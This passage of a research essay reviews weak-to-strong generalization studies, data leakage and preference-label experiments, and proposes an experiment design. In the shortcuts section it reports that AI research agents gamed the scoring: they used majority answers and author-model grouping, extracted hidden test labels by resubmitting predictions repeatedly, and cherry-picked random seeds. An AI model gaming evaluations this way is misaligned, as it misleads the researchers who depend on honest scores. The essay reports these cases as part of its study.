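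Other preference data has given much higher scores. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on weak labels for six public preference datasets, and the students often matched or came close to their ceilings. These datasets may have leaked, which would again fit the suspicion about answers, but the gap between supervisor and ceiling was sometimes too small for PGR to mean much. One PGR was 1,537.5% and another was −1,315.4%. A student gets the first score if it beats its supervisor by 1.23 percentage points and the ceiling model beats the supervisor by 0.08.

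One student's accuracy exceeded its supervisor's by 1.48 points on the harmlessness dataset that supplied its training items, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels leads a model to favor features specific to one dataset. If so, part of a student's measured gain comes from those features rather than from remembered answers or the skill the experiment is meant to elicit.

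### From 0.23 to 0.97 on the same data

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Wen and colleagues took more care to prevent the student from relying on memorised answers. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The tasks were to choose the better of two chat replies and to judge computer programs and solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers required that memorising the pretraining data not be enough to solve a task. This is a weaker condition than keeping every answer out of that data. Some of the mathematics problems came from the 2024 AIME, whose answers were online before the student model existed.

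Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat preferences. Their best PGR was 0.23, and most of the methods scored around 0.2. The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000 of computing costs, PGR had reached 0.97. The low scores of the existing methods are therefore little evidence that weak labels achieve less when memory doesn't help.

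The models and data were the same in both cases, so the student had memorised exactly as much when PGR was 0.23 as when it was 0.97, and the low score came from the methods. Changing the method on one dataset changed PGR by more than the difference Burns and colleagues found between language tasks and preferences. A comparison of leaked and unleaked data therefore has to use the same method on both, and preferably repeat this with several methods.

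Some of the new methods needed little from the supervisor because they looked for what the student already represented. One, with a PGR of 0.93, relied on the fact that a good judge prefers the same reply whichever of the two comes first. It searched the student's internal activity for a direction with this consistency, which required no labels. Such a direction sorts replies into two groups but doesn't show which group is better, so the method used a single bit of information from the weak labels to choose the interpretation that most of them supported. It then trained the student mostly on items where the direction and the supervisor agreed.

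The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the AI researchers could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one trained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Performance on other tasks is a better test. According to Anthropic's companion post, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code, so its success depended on how easily the student's knowledge could be elicited.

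Wen and colleagues also ran a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, using a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. For each item, the method estimates how far to trust the supervisor's label and how far to trust the strong model's own preference. It raised the score on a test of chat helpfulness by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit those preferences because they only asked the model to choose between the letters A and B. This was a single trial of one method, and the 0.5-point gain can't be compared with the 0.78 because it isn't a PGR.

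In a later study, Anthropic had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed extra training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of alignment failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 chose its methods by their scores on public benchmarks. Correct answers therefore guided the training, so the study provides little evidence about weak labels.

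### Shortcuts that need neither memory nor skill

On mathematics and code, the AI researchers found ways to score well without using the weak labels or the student's abilities. In the mathematics task, the student had to judge several solutions to each problem, and one AI researcher noticed that the most common final answer was usually right. If six of ten solutions give the answer 5 and the other four give 3, 7, 8 and 12, a program can mark the six correct and the rest wrong without remembering the problem or doing any mathematics.

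The code task had similar weaknesses. The AI researchers found a way to group programs by the language model that had written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. They also wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Anthropic's staff detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks.

A student can therefore score well on data that rules out recall without using the skill the experimenter wants to measure. Testing on harder problems doesn't necessarily expose this, because some shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on harder problems. Two control runs might expose it. One replaces the weak labels with random ones, and if accuracy stays high, the supervisor contributed nothing. The other replaces the student with a model that can't do the task, and if accuracy still stays high, the student's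 skill contributed nothing.

The experimenters removed every label from the AI researchers' workspace, but the AI researchers recovered some test labels through the scoring system, which they could use without limit. An AI researcher could change its prediction for one item, resubmit all its predictions and see whether PGR rose. If it did, the new prediction was right. The AI researchers used this method to find the labels of the five items they were least sure about.

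### Political leaning, toxicity and agreement

Data can also produce misleading results when the student has the skill but another feature of the items is more salient. Canavan and colleagues studied this with methods that use no labels and with methods that train on correct labels for a much easier task, such as comparing the sizes of two numbers.

In Canavan and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the size of the effect depended on the irrelevant feature. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. They think this is because a person's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

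They found the same problem in data where nobody had planted the feature. One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even with a prompt about correctness, nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. The exceptions combined many directions in the model's internal activity instead of relying on one. On comments from a news site, nearly every method tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt was only about explicitness.

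Withholding answers wouldn't prevent this. If an experimenter deleted every fact-check of the LIAR statements, the statements would still sound left-wing or right-wing. Deleting all human fact-checking could make the problem worse, because it would remove text that makes truth salient and leave the political text in place. A student without the skill of judging facts would be even less likely to sort statements by truth. When the feature is a character's agreement in the test prompt, removing pretraining data doesn't remove the feature from the prompt.

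Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods. A supervisor's labels could help by showing the student which feature matters, but whether they do depends on the supervisor's errors. If the labels match correctness on 60% of statements and political leaning on 70%, then leaning, already the more salient feature, also fits the labels better. The auxiliary confidence loss could make this worse, because it strengthens whatever the student already predicts confidently.

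### Questions without a definite answer

Supervisors will sometimes face questions of value, which have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. Ideally, a method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political claims near the middle.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics when mathematical and political items had equal weight. If a method gave every political claim the same middling score, nearly all the variation would come from the mathematics. The share was below 60% for every method they tested, although some methods were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In one case, a method that fed the model's own predictions back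 into its prompts called all the liberal claims correct.

The mixture is artificial, and some methods did badly simply because they learned to tell mathematics from politics. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on leakage, because a question with no correct answer has nothing to leak or withhold. PGR can't detect the problem, because it requires correct labels for the test items. A student could have a PGR of 1 on the mathematics and still be unjustifiably confident about everything else.

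### Four students with the same ceiling

To find out whether leakage itself matters, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the task, supervisor and training method the same. One way would be to add leaked answers to the earlier comparison between learning from books and learning from rewards. The experiment would use four students that can all judge products of four-digit numbers equally well. Two have learned long multiplication from school arithmetic books, and two from a calculator program that rewards correct products. One student from each pair has also read the products that appear in the experiment. All four would then train on the same weak labels.

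The table shows the PGRs to expect under four hypotheses.

| What the student has read | Leakage has no effect | Only answers matter | Only demonstrations matter | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and demonstrations | same | high | high | high |
| Demonstrations only | same | low | high | high |
| Answers only | same | high | low | high |
| Neither | same | low | low | low |

People who would withhold only the answers should expect the results in the second column, where demonstrations make no difference. People who think this isn't enough should expect the results in one of the last two columns, where a student that has read only demonstrations does as well as one that has also read the answers. People who would remove the skill itself can't make a clear prediction, because all four students have the skill and a fifth student without it could not have the same ceiling.

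Suppose the four PGRs, from top to bottom, were 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Answers would then raise PGR by 0.2, with or without demonstrations, and demonstrations would raise it by 0.1. Real results would probably be less tidy than these.

The ceilings are hard to make equal. If all four students can work out 90% of the verdicts, the two that also remember products will have ceilings above 90%, and weakening their skill to compensate would introduce another difference. It is better to score only the items that all four ceiling models judge correctly, so that each ceiling is 100%. Some of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses, so the experimenter should select the items with one set of ceiling models and check them with a second set.

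The leaked products should include those from both the training items and the test. A student learns from the training items whether to rely on memory, calculation or the supervisor's two checks. If it had read only the test products, it could not learn from training that memory is useful.

The experiment would also need to be fairly large. If the supervisor is right on 60% of the selected items, a difference of 0.1 in PGR is 4 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 items and students that score around 80%, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 1.8 points, so several thousand items would be safer. Each student should also be finetuned more than once, since results vary between runs.

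Even in a large experiment, the extra salience that the calculator's rewards may give to correctness could hide a real benefit of demonstrations.

### Studies that carry out part of the design

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) compared models trained with and without the answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining four small models on 25 billion tokens, once with five copies of the test items from two benchmarks near the start and once without them. Both versions also trained on plenty of other mathematics and code, so demonstrations were present throughout.

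By the end of this pretraining, the leak had little visible effect. But when the researchers finetuned the models on uncontaminated training items, the models that had read the test items regained their advantage, which was above 2 percentage points in nearly every case and reached 4. After ordinary finetuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks and not on similar ones that had not leaked. The pattern across models is more convincing than any individual difference, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives each difference a margin of error of nearly 4 points when accuracy is around 50%.

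These finetuned models correspond to ceiling models because they trained on correct labels. The results therefore suggest that leaked answers can raise the ceiling, but not that they inflate PGR, which also depends on how much the student gains. Nobody seems to have measured that gain.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also found that answers and demonstrations are easy to confuse. After reinforcement learning, the models that had read the leaked items did better on the similar unleaked benchmarks too, though by a smaller margin. The researchers suspect that the leaked items served as high-quality examples in the test's exact format. An experimenter who wants to vary only the answers should therefore insert the products without the working.

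Other studies report different effects of finetuning on leaked answers. *Contamination Means Overestimation* (2025) reports that leaks raised the scores of GPT-2 and similar code models before finetuning, but large-scale finetuning removed the effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), finetuning on a benchmark's training items could make a model's predictions on the test items better or worse, depending on its exposure to the test in pretraining. Models with high exposure partly forgot the test while improving on new problems. Weak-label training might likewise erase some leaked answers, so an experimenter should measure recall before and after it.

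There is less evidence about demonstrations. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that using knowledge of the test task in training distorts comparisons between models, even when no test data has leaked. Their distinction between this kind of training and leaked test data is similar to the one between demonstrations and answers, but they do not study weak supervisors.

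Yao and colleagues did use weak labels, but they varied the amount of pretraining, which affects answers, demonstrations and skill together, and possibly the ceiling as well. Their results therefore can't separate the explanations.

The full design may need only two students instead of four, one that learns multiplication from books and one that learns it from the calculator program. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the correct answers to some benchmark questions into a model's pretraining data, between 4 and 144 times each, and kept 10,000 other questions out. An experimenter could do the same with products of four-digit numbers, so that each student has read the answers to only some items. However, a student that can rely on memory for half of its training items may learn a different rule from one that has to work out all of them.
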